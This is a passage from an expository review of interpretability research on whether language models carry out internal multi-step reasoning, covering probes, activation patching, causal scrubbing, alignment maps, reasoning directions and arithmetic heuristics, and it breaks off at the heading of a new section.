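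Even when a probe finds an intermediate result in the model's activations, the model may not use it, just as a speedometer shows a car's speed but doesn't control it. The probe may also compute part of the result itself. Attention copies much of a problem's text from one position to another, so the activations may hold only the rules, which a powerful enough probe could apply. Researchers guard against this by using very simple probes and by training the same probe on a network with random weights for comparison. These precautions help to show that the trained network produced the result. To find out whether the model's answer depends on that result, researchers have to change the result in the activations and see whether the answer changes.

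### Swapping one intermediate result

Researchers usually make such a change by activation patching, as Lin and colleagues did with their arithmetic network. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for methods of this kind, note that the term also covers setting activations to zero or adding noise to them. "Interchange intervention" refers more narrowly to copying an activation from a run on one real input into a run on another. Its advantage is that the component only takes values the model could have produced itself.

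For the wumpus task, the experimenter needs two problems. The first is the donor:

> Every wumpus is a tumpus. Every tumpus is a rompus. Every rompus is bright. Every vumpus is dull. Max is a wumpus. Is Max bright?

The other is the recipient. Here the tumpus is a vumpus, and the colours have changed places:

> Every wumpus is a tumpus. Every tumpus is a vumpus. Every rompus is dull. Every vumpus is bright. Max is a wumpus. Is Max bright?

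The answer to both is yes. The experiment then has four steps:

1. Run the model on the donor and save the activation that, by hypothesis, holds "Max is a rompus".
2. Run the model on the recipient and check that it answers "yes".
3. Run the recipient again, but replace the activation at the same layer and position with the saved one. Let the remaining layers continue from there.
4. Compare the new answer with the prediction, which is "no".

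The prediction is "no" because the later layers now receive the information that Max is a rompus, and rompuses are dull under the recipient's rules. Neither problem has this answer on its own. If the saved activation carried only the donor's answer, the model would still output "yes". Experimenters don't know in advance which layer and position hold the result, so they repeat the swap at many of them.

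Mueller and colleagues count a step of the hypothesised algorithm as located when changing it there has the same effect as changing the component in the model. Interchange intervention accuracy measures how often this is so. Let $r_i$ be the recipient in run $i$ and $d_i$ the donor, and let $r_i \leftarrow d_i$ stand for the recipient with the donor's intermediate result. Over $N$ runs,

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\text{model}(r_i \leftarrow d_i) = \text{algorithm}(r_i \leftarrow d_i)\big]$$

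where the bracket counts as 1 if the two answers agree and 0 if they don't. Here are ten invented runs. In each, the donor and the recipient have the same answer. In runs 7 to 10, Max also becomes the same creature in both, so the swap should change nothing.

| Run | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer before the swap | yes | yes | no | no | yes | no | yes | no | yes | no |
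| Predicted answer | no | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| Model's answer | no | no | yes | no | no | yes | yes | no | no | no |

The model's answer matches the prediction in every run except 4 and 9, so the accuracy is 80%. An activation with no influence would still have scored 40%, because the model's original answer already matches the prediction in the last four runs. The 80% is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, and researchers disagree about how much even a perfect score proves.

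### A small network that searches backwards

*A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task* (Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues, 2024) gives an unusually complete account of such an algorithm. The researchers trained a small transformer to find paths in trees, a version of Saparov and He's deduction task without the English. A program draws a random tree of 16 numbered nodes, each with at most two branches leading down, and picks one of the end points, or leaves, as the goal. The transformer receives the tree's links in shuffled order, then the goal and the root, which is the node at the top. It has to write the path from the root to the goal.

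The hard part is choosing the right branch at a fork, because the goal may be several links further down. The network outputs only the path itself, so it has to compute which branch leads to the goal within a single forward pass.

The network has 1.2 million parameters and six layers, each with one attention head. After training on 150,000 trees, it wrote the whole path correctly for 99.7% of 15,000 new trees. The training trees were a tiny fraction of all possible trees, so it can't have memorised every possible tree.

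Brinkmann and colleagues found that the network starts at the goal and works up the tree toward the root. This avoids having to choose a branch at each fork, because a node can have two children but only one parent. Suppose the path runs from the root A through B, C, D and E to the goal G. The table shows what each layer adds at the last position in the text, where the network has to choose the next node.

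| Layer | What the attention head adds at the last position |
|---|---|
| 1 | G, the goal |
| 2 | E |
| 3 | D |
| 4 | C |
| 5 | B |
| 6 | A |

The first layer also prepares the list of links by copying the name of each link's upper node to the position of its lower node. A later layer that has reached E can then find the position that holds E as a lower node and copy D from it. Brinkmann and colleagues use the term "deduction heads" for the heads that do this. The network writes B because B is the node just below A on the upward path.

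Probes supported the account of the first layer. The probes' score for reading a whole link from the position of its lower node rose from 0.11 before that layer to 1.00 after it, on a scale from 0 to 1.

For the climb itself, the researchers used a causal test known as causal scrubbing. If the head in layer 3 adds only the node two links above the goal, then its output on any other tree with the same node in that place should do just as well. They made such swaps for each head and calculated how much of the network's performance survived:

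$$\frac{L_{\text{scrubbed}} - L_{\text{random}}}{L_{\text{model}} - L_{\text{random}}}$$

$L$ is the loss, a measure of error, and $L_{\text{random}}$ is the loss of a network that gives every token the same probability. The result is 1 if the swaps do no harm and 0 if they raise the loss to $L_{\text{random}}$. It was close to 1 for all paths of up to five links. Unlike the wumpus swap, this test is expected to leave the answer unchanged, even though the rest of the tree is different. If the heads had passed on anything else that the network needed, the swaps would have supplied the wrong version of it.

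This climb can cover at most five links, because the first layer prepares the links and each of the other five layers climbs one. For longer paths, the network uses positions in the text whose contents it no longer needs, such as commas, as working memory. Brinkmann and colleagues call these register tokens. While the last position climbs from the goal, the register tokens climb from other nodes, and the network later joins the stretches where they overlap. For example, if a comma holds the stretch from the root down to K and the last position holds the stretch from K down to the goal, together they give the whole path.

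A probe could read these stretches from the register tokens with a score of 0.93. The researchers then replaced the activations at those positions after the fourth layer with activations from another tree. The swap had no effect on paths of up to four links and very little on paths of five, but it clearly changed predictions on longer ones. So the network uses the partial results it stores, but only when the simple climb is too short to cover the path.

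The network doesn't depend on them entirely, however. Its last two layers also apply a rule of thumb that steers it away from leaves, by raising the probability of any node directly below the current one that has branches of its own. This is sensible when the goal is far away, because the next node then can't be a leaf. It also works well in these trees, since a long path uses up most of the 16 nodes and leaves few for side branches. The evidence for this rule is weaker, because it comes from probes and an analysis of the weights.

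If reasoning means running an internal algorithm, the network reasons on paths of up to five links. On longer paths, it combines partial searches with an educated guess. Its 99.7% score doesn't show the path length at which this change happens.

These results come from one small network. Its vocabulary made the task easier by giving each node two tokens, one for when it is the upper end of a link and one for when it is the lower end. The analysis covers only lists that start with the leaves and end at the root, although the network trained on shuffled ones. Brinkmann and colleagues say that it is unclear whether large language models use similar mechanisms, and that their findings don't show that transformers have general reasoning abilities.

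### How many steps fit into one pass

The register tokens suggest that a network can do better than one step per layer. Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Limit Analysis for Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Tasks with Information Propagation Rules*, calculated how much better. They assumed that the first layer joins the two halves of each fact, as in Brinkmann's network. After that, a position can collect everything held by any earlier position with which it has an item in common. For a network with $L$ layers and enough room at each position, the largest number of steps $S$ in one pass then satisfies

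$$2^{L-1} - 1 \;\le\; S \;\le\; \frac{3^{L-1} - 1}{2}$$

A network with three layers can carry out three or four steps, and one with six layers can carry out between 31 and 121, depending on the order of the facts. The lower number is possible in any order.

The case of three layers and four steps shows why. The facts are a→b, b→c, c→d and d→e, and the question is which item is four steps on from a. In the second layer, the question's position collects a→b. If c→d comes after both b→c and d→e in the text, its position collects both in the same layer and then holds the chain from b to e. In the third layer, the question's position, which already holds b, collects that chain and reaches e. But attention only draws on earlier positions. If the facts come in the order of the chain, the position of c→d can't collect d→e, so the question's position reaches only d.

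Tian and colleagues trained three-layer networks and tested them on facts that never occurred in the training data. The best networks reached 99.6% accuracy on three-step problems. On four-step problems, accuracy was about 35% to 40% according to the paper's appendix and 46.1% according to its main text. The network was right on about 90% of four-step problems when c→d came after both its neighbours, and on about 20% otherwise. In a random order, c→d comes after both neighbours in a third of problems, which would give an overall accuracy of about 43%.

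The score near 40% seems to come from a network that can carry out the search for one problem in three and mostly can't for the rest, rather than from a weak grasp of the whole task. Tian and colleagues checked this by disabling single attention links in problems that the network had answered correctly. In a problem with a favourable order, the links it needed lay along the predicted route, but in one with an unfavourable order they formed no clear pattern. They report only this one pair of examples, so it is much weaker evidence than Brinkmann's tests over many trees.

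The theory also doesn't explain why the network scored 25.1% on five-step problems, which should be impossible for it. The network may have located the nearer items in the chain, ruled them out and guessed among the rest.

Combining steps also requires more numbers at each position. A three-layer network with 128 numbers per position solved 11.9% of the three-step problems, and one with 512 solved 99.6%. With a fourth layer, which allows one step at a time, 128 numbers were enough. Brinkmann's network also had 128, which may be part of the reason it climbs one link per layer.

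InstructGPT's accuracy on wumpus problems also depended on the order of the rules. But InstructGPT could write out its steps and had far more layers, so the cause may well have been different.

### A plan before the first word

A model that writes out its steps doesn't have to do everything in one pass, but it still has to decide which step to write first. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, studied this decision in a network about the size of the smallest GPT-2. They trained it from scratch on generated word problems about quantities such as the number of backpacks in each classroom of a school. Most problems mention quantities that the answer doesn't require. The solutions in the training data calculate only the necessary ones, each after the quantities it depends on.

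The network solved about 99% of new problems of the sizes it had trained on, and many longer ones. It hardly ever calculated a quantity it didn't need. A solver that started calculating without first working out which quantities it needed would waste steps, so the network must identify the necessary quantities early on.

Ye and colleagues looked for this plan with six kinds of probe. Each tested whether the network's activations showed one fact about a quantity: whether the answer requires it, whether it depends on some other quantity, whether the network has already calculated it, what its value is, whether the network could calculate it next, and whether it is both required and ready to be calculated. At the end of the question, before the network had written anything, the first of these probes was right 99.8% of the time on problems with 15 operations. It was right 94.7% of the time on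 problems with 23 operations, more than in any training example.

Some of the network's mistakes were visible in its activations before it wrote the first word of the solution. Ye and colleagues asked new questions about existing problems, which made the network write more unnecessary steps than usual. On one set of these problems, the probe classified 93% to 96% of all quantities correctly. For the unnecessary quantities that the network went on to calculate, it was right only 32% to 49% of the time, mostly classifying them as necessary.

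The two sets of errors would be unlikely to coincide like this if the information that the probe reads had nothing to do with the network's choices. But they could still have a common cause, such as a confusing sentence that separately causes errors in the part of the network that the probe reads and the part that chooses the next step. An interchange intervention could help to distinguish these explanations. If the network uses the information to choose its steps, swapping in activations from a problem where a quantity is necessary should make it start to calculate that quantity in a problem where it isn't necessary.

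Ye and colleagues also report that the network computes which quantities depend on which before the question appears, even for quantities that turn out not to matter. Their method makes this hard to establish, because they test each quantity by adding its description to the end of the problem and running the trained network on the longer text. The network might compute the dependency only when it processes that description. The comparison with a random network shows that training made this computation possible, but doesn't show when it happens.

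Depth mattered even though the network wrote out its solutions. A 16-layer model solved longer problems than a four-layer model with twice as many parameters. Ye and colleagues attribute this to the silent planning, which must fit into one pass no matter how many steps the network writes afterwards.

### Rules and facts in pretrained models

Small networks trained on a single task may not work like language models trained on ordinary text. *A Implies B* (2024), by researchers at Purdue University and Google, looks for an algorithm in three pretrained models, Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-2-27B. In a typical problem, the rules are "A or B implies C" and "D implies E", A is true, B is false and D is true, and the model must find the truth value of C. With four or six solved examples in the prompt, the models gave a correct proof and answer in about 70% to 86% of cases.

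The proof should begin with "A is true". Choosing that first letter already takes several steps, because the model has to find the rule that concludes C, look up the facts about A and B, and identify A as what makes the "or" true. The researchers studied the forward pass that produces this letter. They changed only the question, from C to E, so that the proof should begin with D. Then they copied activations from one version to the other, one attention head at a time, and measured how far the model's output shifted between A and D.

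In Gemma-2-9B, 13 attention heads in four groups accounted for most of the effect. One group finds the rule the question is about. Another moves that information to the position where the answer begins. A third attends to the relevant facts, and the last selects the letter that should start the proof.

To test whether these heads are enough, the researchers let only them respond to the real question and held all other heads at the values they had for the other question. They scored the result as a fraction of the intact model's preference for the right letter. A score of 1 means the preference is as strong as in the intact model, and −1 means an equally strong preference for the other question's letter.

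| Heads that respond to the real question | Score |
|---|---|
| None | −1.00 |
| All 13 | 0.94 |
| All but the rule-finding heads | −0.97 |
| All but the rule-moving heads | −0.40 |
| All but the fact-processing heads | 0.17 |
| All but the decision heads | −1.11 |

In a more specific test, the researchers swapped the positions of the two rules in the text, which doesn't affect the answer. They copied over only the part of each head's input that encodes where a rule is. As predicted, this disturbed the rule-finding heads the most, because it directed them to the wrong rule.

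This is strong evidence that a pretrained model can carry out a sensible sequence of operations and that its answer depends on each of them. But the intermediate results are mostly locations in the prompt, such as where the relevant rule or fact appears. None is a new conclusion, like "Max is a rompus", that serves as a premise for the next step. The researchers say they still need to test longer chains.

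They also trained three-layer networks on the same task, and these worked differently. They were almost always right, but they mixed processing the facts with writing the proof, and part of the answer was already readable after the second layer. The pretrained models did little with the rules and facts until they reached the question, which the researchers call lazy reasoning. Gemma-2-27B had additional heads that respond to the words "and" and "or", and it did more of the work in parallel than the smaller models. These differences are a good reason not to assume that a large model searches a tree the way Brinkmann's network does.

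### Two-step recall in large models

The best-known test of an intermediate result in a commercial model is in Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025). The paper studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, the company's lightweight model at the time. When given "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" to complete, the model answered "Austin". A person would first conclude that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas. But the model might simply have learned to associate "Dallas", "state" and "capital" with "Austin".

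Individual activations in a large model rarely correspond to one concept. The researchers therefore built a second model that imitates the original using 30 million features, many of which have a recognisable meaning, such as Texas. A graph of the connections between features suggested a path from Dallas to Texas and from there, together with "capital", to Austin. This path was only a hypothesis about the original model, so they tested it there.

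When they suppressed the features for Dallas, the features for Texas weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for "capital", the Texas features hardly changed. Finally, they suppressed the Texas features and switched on the California features they had found with a similar sentence about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento".

That last test resembles the wumpus swap. The sentence still mentions Dallas, which we wouldn't expect to lead to "Sacramento" by association alone, so the answer must have depended on the state in between. Unlike in a pure interchange intervention, the researchers chose how strongly to suppress and activate the features. Replacing Texas with something other than an American state required a stronger intervention.

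Lindsey and colleagues also found signs of a shortcut in the same model, operating alongside the path through Texas. It is unclear whether this counts as reasoning under the internal-algorithm definition, which requires the answer to depend on the intermediate result but doesn't specify how much. The researchers caution that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that their published examples are successes. The Texas example shows that the model can combine two facts internally, but not how often it does so.

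The same work contains causal evidence for planning, which Ye and colleagues had looked for with probes. When Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a rhyming couplet, features for possible rhyme words such as "rabbit" were often active at the line break before the second line. Suppressing these features and activating one for "green" changed how the second line ended, but only when the researchers intervened at the line break. They found such planned words in about half the poems they examined.

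More recently, *Bridge Routing Heads* (2026) examined two-step recall in Qwen and Llama models. It identifies attention heads that carry what researchers call the bridge, the unstated item that connects the two facts, as Texas does. Some of these heads are specific to one language. Replacing the output of the language-specific heads with its average made the right answer less likely in every model and language. The effect was small, but at least eight times as large as when the same was done to random heads. Strengthening the language-specific heads on questions that the models had got wrong raised accuracy, and more strengthening raised it further.

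These changes show that the heads contribute to the answer, but they don't put a different bridge in place and predict a different answer. The same limitation applies to a common design that adds noise. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) blurs the name of the subject in a question and copies single activations from that run into a normal one. It then measures the effect at position $i$ and layer $l$ as the drop in the probability of the right answer $o$:

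$$IE(i,l) = P_{\text{clean}}[o] - P_{\text{patch}}^{(i,l)}[o]$$

A large drop shows that the model needs something at that place. It can't show whether that something is Texas.

*Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) comes closer to the wumpus swap and adds a step. The researchers showed a multimodal model a national flag and asked, for instance, which administrative division contains that country's capital. The model has to get from the flag to the country, then to the capital, then to the answer. Across 40 questions of this type, changing the model's internal representation of the country alone could redirect the final answer, but changing the representation of the capital as well gave the researchers more control over the answer. If the model had derived the capital only from the country, changing the country should have been enough, so it may have had another route from the flag to the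 capital.

These experiments show that large models, like the small networks, can base an answer on an intermediate result they never write down, but they don't show that large models search. The chains have only two or three steps, while Brinkmann's network climbed five links, and the facts come from training rather than from rules in the prompt. A model that has read about Texas many times might have learned this particular route without learning a general way to link facts. Invented rules would exclude that explanation, so a suitable test would give a large model a five-step wumpus problem and swap the intermediate result at each step. The model would have to answer without writing out any steps, because otherwise it could read the intermediate results from its own text.

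## What interventions on a model's internals can establish

Suppose researchers try the wumpus swap on a large model, and its answer changes from "yes" to "no" as they predicted. It takes several more steps to conclude that the model reasons:

1. Replacing the activation changes the answer as the hypothesised algorithm predicts.
2. So the activation holds the intermediate result, and the model uses it to reach the answer.
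3. So the model carries out that algorithm, on these problems and on similar ones.
4. So the model reasons.

The experiment shows only the first of these, and each of the others could still be false.

### What each claim needs

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, match claims about a model's internals to the evidence they need. They borrow a scheme from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who distinguished questions about what goes together, what happens when someone changes something, and what would have happened in one particular case. Applied to the wumpus problem, it looks like this:

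| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The activations contain "Max is a rompus" | A probe that reads it correctly on new problems |
| Changing these activations changes the answer | Swaps, averaged over a stated set of problems |
| On this problem, the model would have answered differently without them | The same problem without them, and a statement of what stays fixed |
| This is *the* mechanism | All of the above, and evidence against other routes |

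In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that the wording of roughly half allowed a stronger reading than the evidence supported. That figure depends on how they read common verbs. For example, they count "encodes" as possibly a stronger claim, though some researchers may mean only that a probe can recover the information. They blame the field's loose vocabulary and don't call the findings unreliable.

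Calling a set of components "the mechanism" because changing them changes the answer is a common overstatement. The model may have another route to the same answer, such as the apparent shortcut from Dallas to Austin that Lindsey and colleagues found alongside the path through Texas. Joshi and colleagues therefore favour testing in both directions, by restoring an activation to a run that lacks it and removing it from a run that has it. Removal can still mislead, because an intervention sometimes changes the mechanism it is meant to measure.

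They also think that claims about what would have happened in a single case mostly can't be verified without further assumptions. This seems too pessimistic for neural networks. A researcher can run the same prompt twice and change one activation the second time, whereas a doctor can't give the same patient both a drug and a placebo at the same moment. The difficulty is choosing the replacement value, because zero, an average and a value from another problem can all give different results.

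### Matching any network to any algorithm

Researchers have to know where an intermediate result is stored before they can swap it. A network may spread one result over many neurons (the individual units whose values make up the activations) and use each neuron for several results. Suppose $a$ is 1 if Max is a rompus and −1 if he is a vumpus, and $b$ is 1 if rompuses are bright and −1 if they are dull. A network could store these two facts in two neurons that hold $a + b$ and $a - b$.

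In the donor, Max is a rompus and rompuses are dull, so the neurons have values 0 and 2. In the recipient, Max is a vumpus and rompuses are bright, so the values are 0 and −2. The experimenter wants to change only the recipient's creature, which should give 2 and 0. Copying the first neuron's value from the donor changes nothing, and copying the second's changes both facts. But half the sum of the two values is $a$ and half their difference is $b$, so the experimenter can calculate both, replace the recipient's $a$ with the donor's, and convert the result back into neuron values.

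Researchers call such a conversion an alignment map. If $\phi$ is the map and $h_r$ and $h_d$ are the activations of the recipient and the donor, the new activations are

$$h' = \phi^{-1}\big(\text{swap}(\phi(h_r), \phi(h_d))\big)$$

where "swap" copies the chosen part from the donor and leaves the rest. In real networks nobody knows the right map in advance. A method called distributed alignment search trains one, adjusting it until the network's answers after the swaps match the algorithm's predictions as often as possible. The danger is that a flexible map can learn to produce the match by itself.

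Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that any network can be perfectly matched to any algorithm for the same task if there are no limits on the map between them. They assume that the possible inputs can be numbered one by one, that different inputs never produce identical activations in any layer, and that every layer has activations that lead to each possible output. They also assume that the network has enough neurons in the right order and that it solves the task.

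Roughly, the proof works because every input produces distinct activations, so the map can handle each input separately. A swap usually creates a mixture of donor and recipient that no ordinary input produces. Nothing determines which activations correspond to this mixture, so the map can assign it activations that lead to the predicted answer. The map then works like the lookup table from the wumpus example, with an entry for every pair of problems.

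The experiments show that training can find such maps. The task was to complete sentences like "Anna and Ben went to the bakery. Ben gave a roll to", where the answer is "Anna". The hypothesised algorithm's only intermediate result is whether the giver is the first or the second person named. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. With a complicated map, the models matched the algorithm perfectly at every size, even when their weights were still random. An untrained model can't do the task, so the match must have come from the map.

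### Simple maps and new inputs

Researchers usually respond by allowing only linear maps, like the half-sums and half-differences above, because these are less able to do the task themselves. In the largest Pythia model, the match under a linear map improved roughly in step with the model's own accuracy during training, whereas the most complicated map gave an almost perfect match throughout.

This restriction assumes networks store their intermediate results linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known counterexample in a pretrained large language model, though small recurrent networks do store sequences non-linearly. Counterexamples may be missing partly because researchers usually search with linear methods. Sutter and colleagues lean towards linear maps for this task but admit they can't justify this formally. Their linear map sometimes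 matched the algorithm more often than the model solved the task, which suggests that even a linear map can learn part of a task.

A second safeguard is to test the map on new inputs. The complicated maps did well on new sentences with familiar names, but poorly on sentences with names that hadn't occurred in their training. Whether a test on new inputs exposes a bad map therefore depends on what is new about them. For the wumpus problem, it would make sense to train a map on some creatures and test it on others.

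*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that linear maps can also create a false match. Its example is a hypothetical language model that chooses "is" or "are" correctly and has an added neuron that records whether the subject is a man or a woman. No other part of the model reads this neuron, so it can't affect the output.

Suppose the neuron's value is −1 for a man and 1 for a woman. Another part of the model holds −0.5 for a singular subject, and the model writes "is" when that second value is negative and "are" when it is positive. The two values are then −1 and −0.5 for "the man next to the counter", and 1 and −0.5 for "the woman next to the counter". If we apply the earlier map and replace the man's half-sum with the woman's, his half-sum changes from −0.75 to 0.25 and his half-difference stays at −0.25. Converting back gives 0 for gender and 0.5 for number, so the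 model writes "are". This makes it look as though the model follows a rule that women take plural verbs.

In this simple example, an ordinary run would reveal the error, because the model writes "is" after "the woman next to the counter". Removing the gender neuron would also reveal it, because nothing would change. But Sutter and colleagues report that distributed alignment search found similar false features in pretrained models, both for grammatical agreement and for two-digit addition. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning* (2026) points out that a match under intervention can also fail to show where in the network each intermediate result is. Brinkmann and colleagues' account of the tree-searching network is less vulnerable to these problems, because they swapped the whole outputs of attention heads and didn't train a map.

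### A direction for reasoning

Even when an intervention reliably changes a model's answers, researchers may mislabel what they changed. Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) claim in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* that one direction in a model's activations controls the balance between reasoning and recalling facts.

They compared questions that need reasoning with questions that need memory. School-level maths problems went into the first group, and questions about facts such as capital cities went into the second. GPT-4o sorted the questions of MMLU-Pro, a broad collection of exam questions, by giving each a score from 0 (memory) to 1 (reasoning). Hong and colleagues then recorded each model's activations $h(x)$ at the end of every question $x$, before the model had written anything, and subtracted one group's average from the other's:

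$$r = \text{average of } h(x) \text{ over reasoning questions} - \text{average of } h(x) \text{ over memory questions}$$

The further a question's activations lay in direction $r$, the higher the score GPT-4o had tended to give it. The rank correlation was 0.84 in Llama3-8B and 0.75 in Mistral-7B. The researchers then added a multiple of $r$ to the activations for reasoning questions and subtracted a multiple for memory questions, choosing the multiples on separate questions. The table gives the percentage of right answers before and after:

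| Model | MMLU-Pro, reasoning | GSM8K | MMLU-Pro, memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 24.2 → 33.5 | 49.0 → 53.1 | 41.1 → 48.3 |
| Gemma2-9B | 29.2 → 44.7 | 61.9 → 63.5 | 37.5 → 50.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 20.8 → 21.7 | 35.1 → 36.2 | 37.8 → 43.6 |
| OLMo2-7B | 11.3 → 16.5 | 11.5 → 12.3 | 19.4 → 25.0 |

So the direction does affect the answers, though the gains on GSM8K are small. Whether it represents reasoning is less clear. GPT-4o judged the questions by their text, so $r$ could reflect textual features that correlate with its judgements, such as numbers or requests to calculate. Hong and colleagues reply that the same direction separates the two groups across subjects, languages and question formats. This rules out some superficial differences, but a maths problem contains numbers in any language. Comparing $r$ with a random direction tuned in the same way would also help to show how much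 of the improvement is specific to $r$.

Hong and colleagues' best evidence comes from GSM-Symbolic, a set of GSM8K maths problems rewritten with new names and numbers. Pushing the models away from the reasoning direction reduced their accuracy more on these problems than on the originals. Hong and colleagues infer that the models partly remember the originals but have to reason about the new ones. However, Długosz and colleagues found that the new problems contain larger numbers, and any disturbance to a model may reduce its accuracy more on harder arithmetic.

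Even if the direction separates reasoning from recall, it doesn't show how a model solves a reasoning problem, because it would be more like a switch between two methods than a step in either.

### Trying to falsify reasoning features

Other researchers have used sparse autoencoders to look for reasoning. These are networks that rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a list of thousands. The researchers pick out as "reasoning features" those that respond more strongly to chains of thought than to ordinary text. But chains of thought also have a typical style, with words like "wait" and "therefore", so these features may be responding to the style rather than to reasoning.

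Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, tried to show that such features respond to the style of reasoning text. They tested 22 combinations of model, layer and reasoning text across six open-weight models. For each combination, they selected the 100 features that best separated the reasoning text from ordinary web text. They then inserted into the ordinary text a few words and short phrases that strongly activated each feature. Between 45% and 90% of the features became more active.

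These percentages include small effects, and Ma and colleagues classified each feature by its strongest reaction across several ways of inserting the words. In the middle layer of Gemma-3-12B where the fewest features reacted to words from maths solutions, 45 of the 100 reacted, but only 23 strongly. In one layer of the smaller Gemma-3-4B, 90 reacted, 63 of them strongly.

Ma and colleagues examined 248 of the features that had passed this test. Google's Gemini 3 Pro guessed what each feature detects, then wrote possible counterexamples to the claim that it detects reasoning. Some of these texts copied the style of reasoning but contained none, such as a complaint about a noisy coffee machine that starts with "Okay, the biggest issue". Others paraphrased reasoning that had activated the feature. A text of the first kind counted against a feature if it produced more than half the feature's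 highest activation on the original reasoning texts. A paraphrase counted against it if it produced less than a twentieth of that activation. Gemini had up to ten rounds for each feature and found counterexamples for all 248. None of the features met Ma and colleagues' definition of a genuine reasoning feature.

The inserted words are strong evidence against many of the features, because a few words can't turn a web page into an argument. The second test is harder to judge, because a capable model with ten attempts might find counterexamples for almost any feature. It would help to run the test on features with a well-established meaning, such as one for French text. If those failed too, the test would be too strict.

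Ma and colleagues also strengthened three of the features in Gemma-3-12B. Accuracy on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% or 33.3%, depending on the feature. The first two drops are large, although the paper describes the changes as minimal or slightly harmful. The questions have four options, so 13.6% is well below chance, and the intervention may have damaged the model's output more generally.

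The two studies reach different conclusions but don't contradict each other. Ma and colleagues tested single features taken from reasoning text, and they accept that reasoning could be spread over many features. Hong and colleagues' direction comes from questions, before the model has written "wait" or anything else. Synthetic tasks are well suited to trying to falsify it in a similar way. "Is Max bright?" and "Is Max a wumpus?" can follow the same list of rules, but the first takes three steps to answer and the second only requires repeating a sentence. If the direction represents reasoning, the model's activation along it should differ between these questions and stay the same when the creature names change.

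### Rules of thumb

An intervention study can also find a real mechanism that is very different from the algorithm people expected. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) used activation patching to find which parts of four pretrained models, including Llama3-8B and Llama3-70B, mattered for completing arithmetic prompts such as "226 − 68 =".

In Llama3-8B, a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position. The second half of the network then builds the answer, and about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, are enough for most of the model's performance. Many of these neurons respond to simple patterns. One is most active when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the probability of answers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even or falls within a certain range.

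Several rules can together solve a subtraction problem that none of them solves alone. In a simplified example, 226 − 68 is roughly 230 − 70, so the answer is near 160. Because the last digits are 6 and 8, the answer ends in 8. The only number within five of 160 that ends in 8 is 158. Neither rule requires subtracting the two numbers in full, and a model could apply both at once.

Nikankin and colleagues sorted 91% of the important neurons into types of rule and tested each type by switching off its neurons. This lowered accuracy from 95% by an average of 29 points on sums to which the rule applied, and by less on other sums. Accuracy didn't fall to zero, partly because other rules still favoured the right answer. They conclude that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a general algorithm or a memorized list of sums.

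This is good evidence that the models don't subtract column by column, but the description of what they do instead is less certain. The researchers chose the types of rule by looking at the neurons' patterns, and they counted a neuron as following a rule if the overlap was above 60%. Neurons that respond to sizes and remainders might also be parts of a single, more systematic method. Other researchers had already found that models fine-tuned on addition represent numbers with wave-like features, which Nikankin and colleagues consider part of a more complex mechanism.

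These models don't reason when they do arithmetic if reasoning means running one general procedure step by step, but that definition is narrow. A person might check a bill by estimating the total and adding the last digits, and few would deny that this involves reasoning. Applying each rule also yields a correct but incomplete conclusion from the numbers, which fits Mondorf and Plank's definition. The models had little chance to use the school method, since Llama3-8B receives every whole number up to 1,000 as a single token rather than as separate digits. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that models that process one digit at a time might work differently.

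A model can also use rules of thumb at one level and follow an orderly procedure at another. In a long written calculation, it might use a bag of rules for each small sum and still do the sums in the right order. The finding counts more heavily against the model's reliability, because a collection of rules can have gaps where a general algorithm has none. When the researchers compared right and wrong answers, they found that the wrong ones occurred because the rules that applied had given the right answer slightly less support in total, not because there were too few rules.

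### The pocket calculator

Even if researchers overcame all these difficulties and proved that a model solves wumpus problems with exactly the algorithm they had predicted, a critic could still object that a pocket calculator runs an algorithm too, and few people would say that it reasons. If an engineer changed the carried digit halfway through a sum, the answer would change as predicted, so the calculator would pass the test for an internal algorithm. Such a mechanism may therefore be necessary for reasoning, but it can't be sufficient.

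One could accept that the calculator reasons about sums, but then nearly every computer program would count as reasoning. One could instead add a condition. Nwadike and colleagues require a search, which excludes column addition but admits a conventional theorem prover, and many critics would put the prover in the same class as the calculator. Boghossian requires the thinker to be responsible for the inference, which excludes both, but no experiment on activations can test for this. The objection therefore succeeds against anyone who treats an internal algorithm as the whole of reasoning.

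Finding the mechanism is useful even if it doesn't settle what "reasoning" means, because it shows which new cases a model will handle. Someone who knows how a calculator adds, and that it has room for eight digits, can predict which sums it will get right without trying them all. Once Lin and colleagues suspected that their network just added up signed numbers, they could predict that it would fail when a problem involved subtracting a variable, which a high score on problems without such subtractions would not have revealed.

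The same kind of prediction can help choose between algorithms that fit the known interventions. One model might solve wumpus problems forwards from Max, and another backwards from "bright". If each can follow only a limited number of branches, extra rules about what else a wumpus is should cause more errors in the first model, and extra rules saying that other creatures are bright should cause more errors in the second. Researchers can generate both kinds of problem and write down the errors they expect before running the model. If the results differ, they should doubt their account of the mechanism, even if every earlier swap had the predicted effect.

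## Whether the written steps produce the answer

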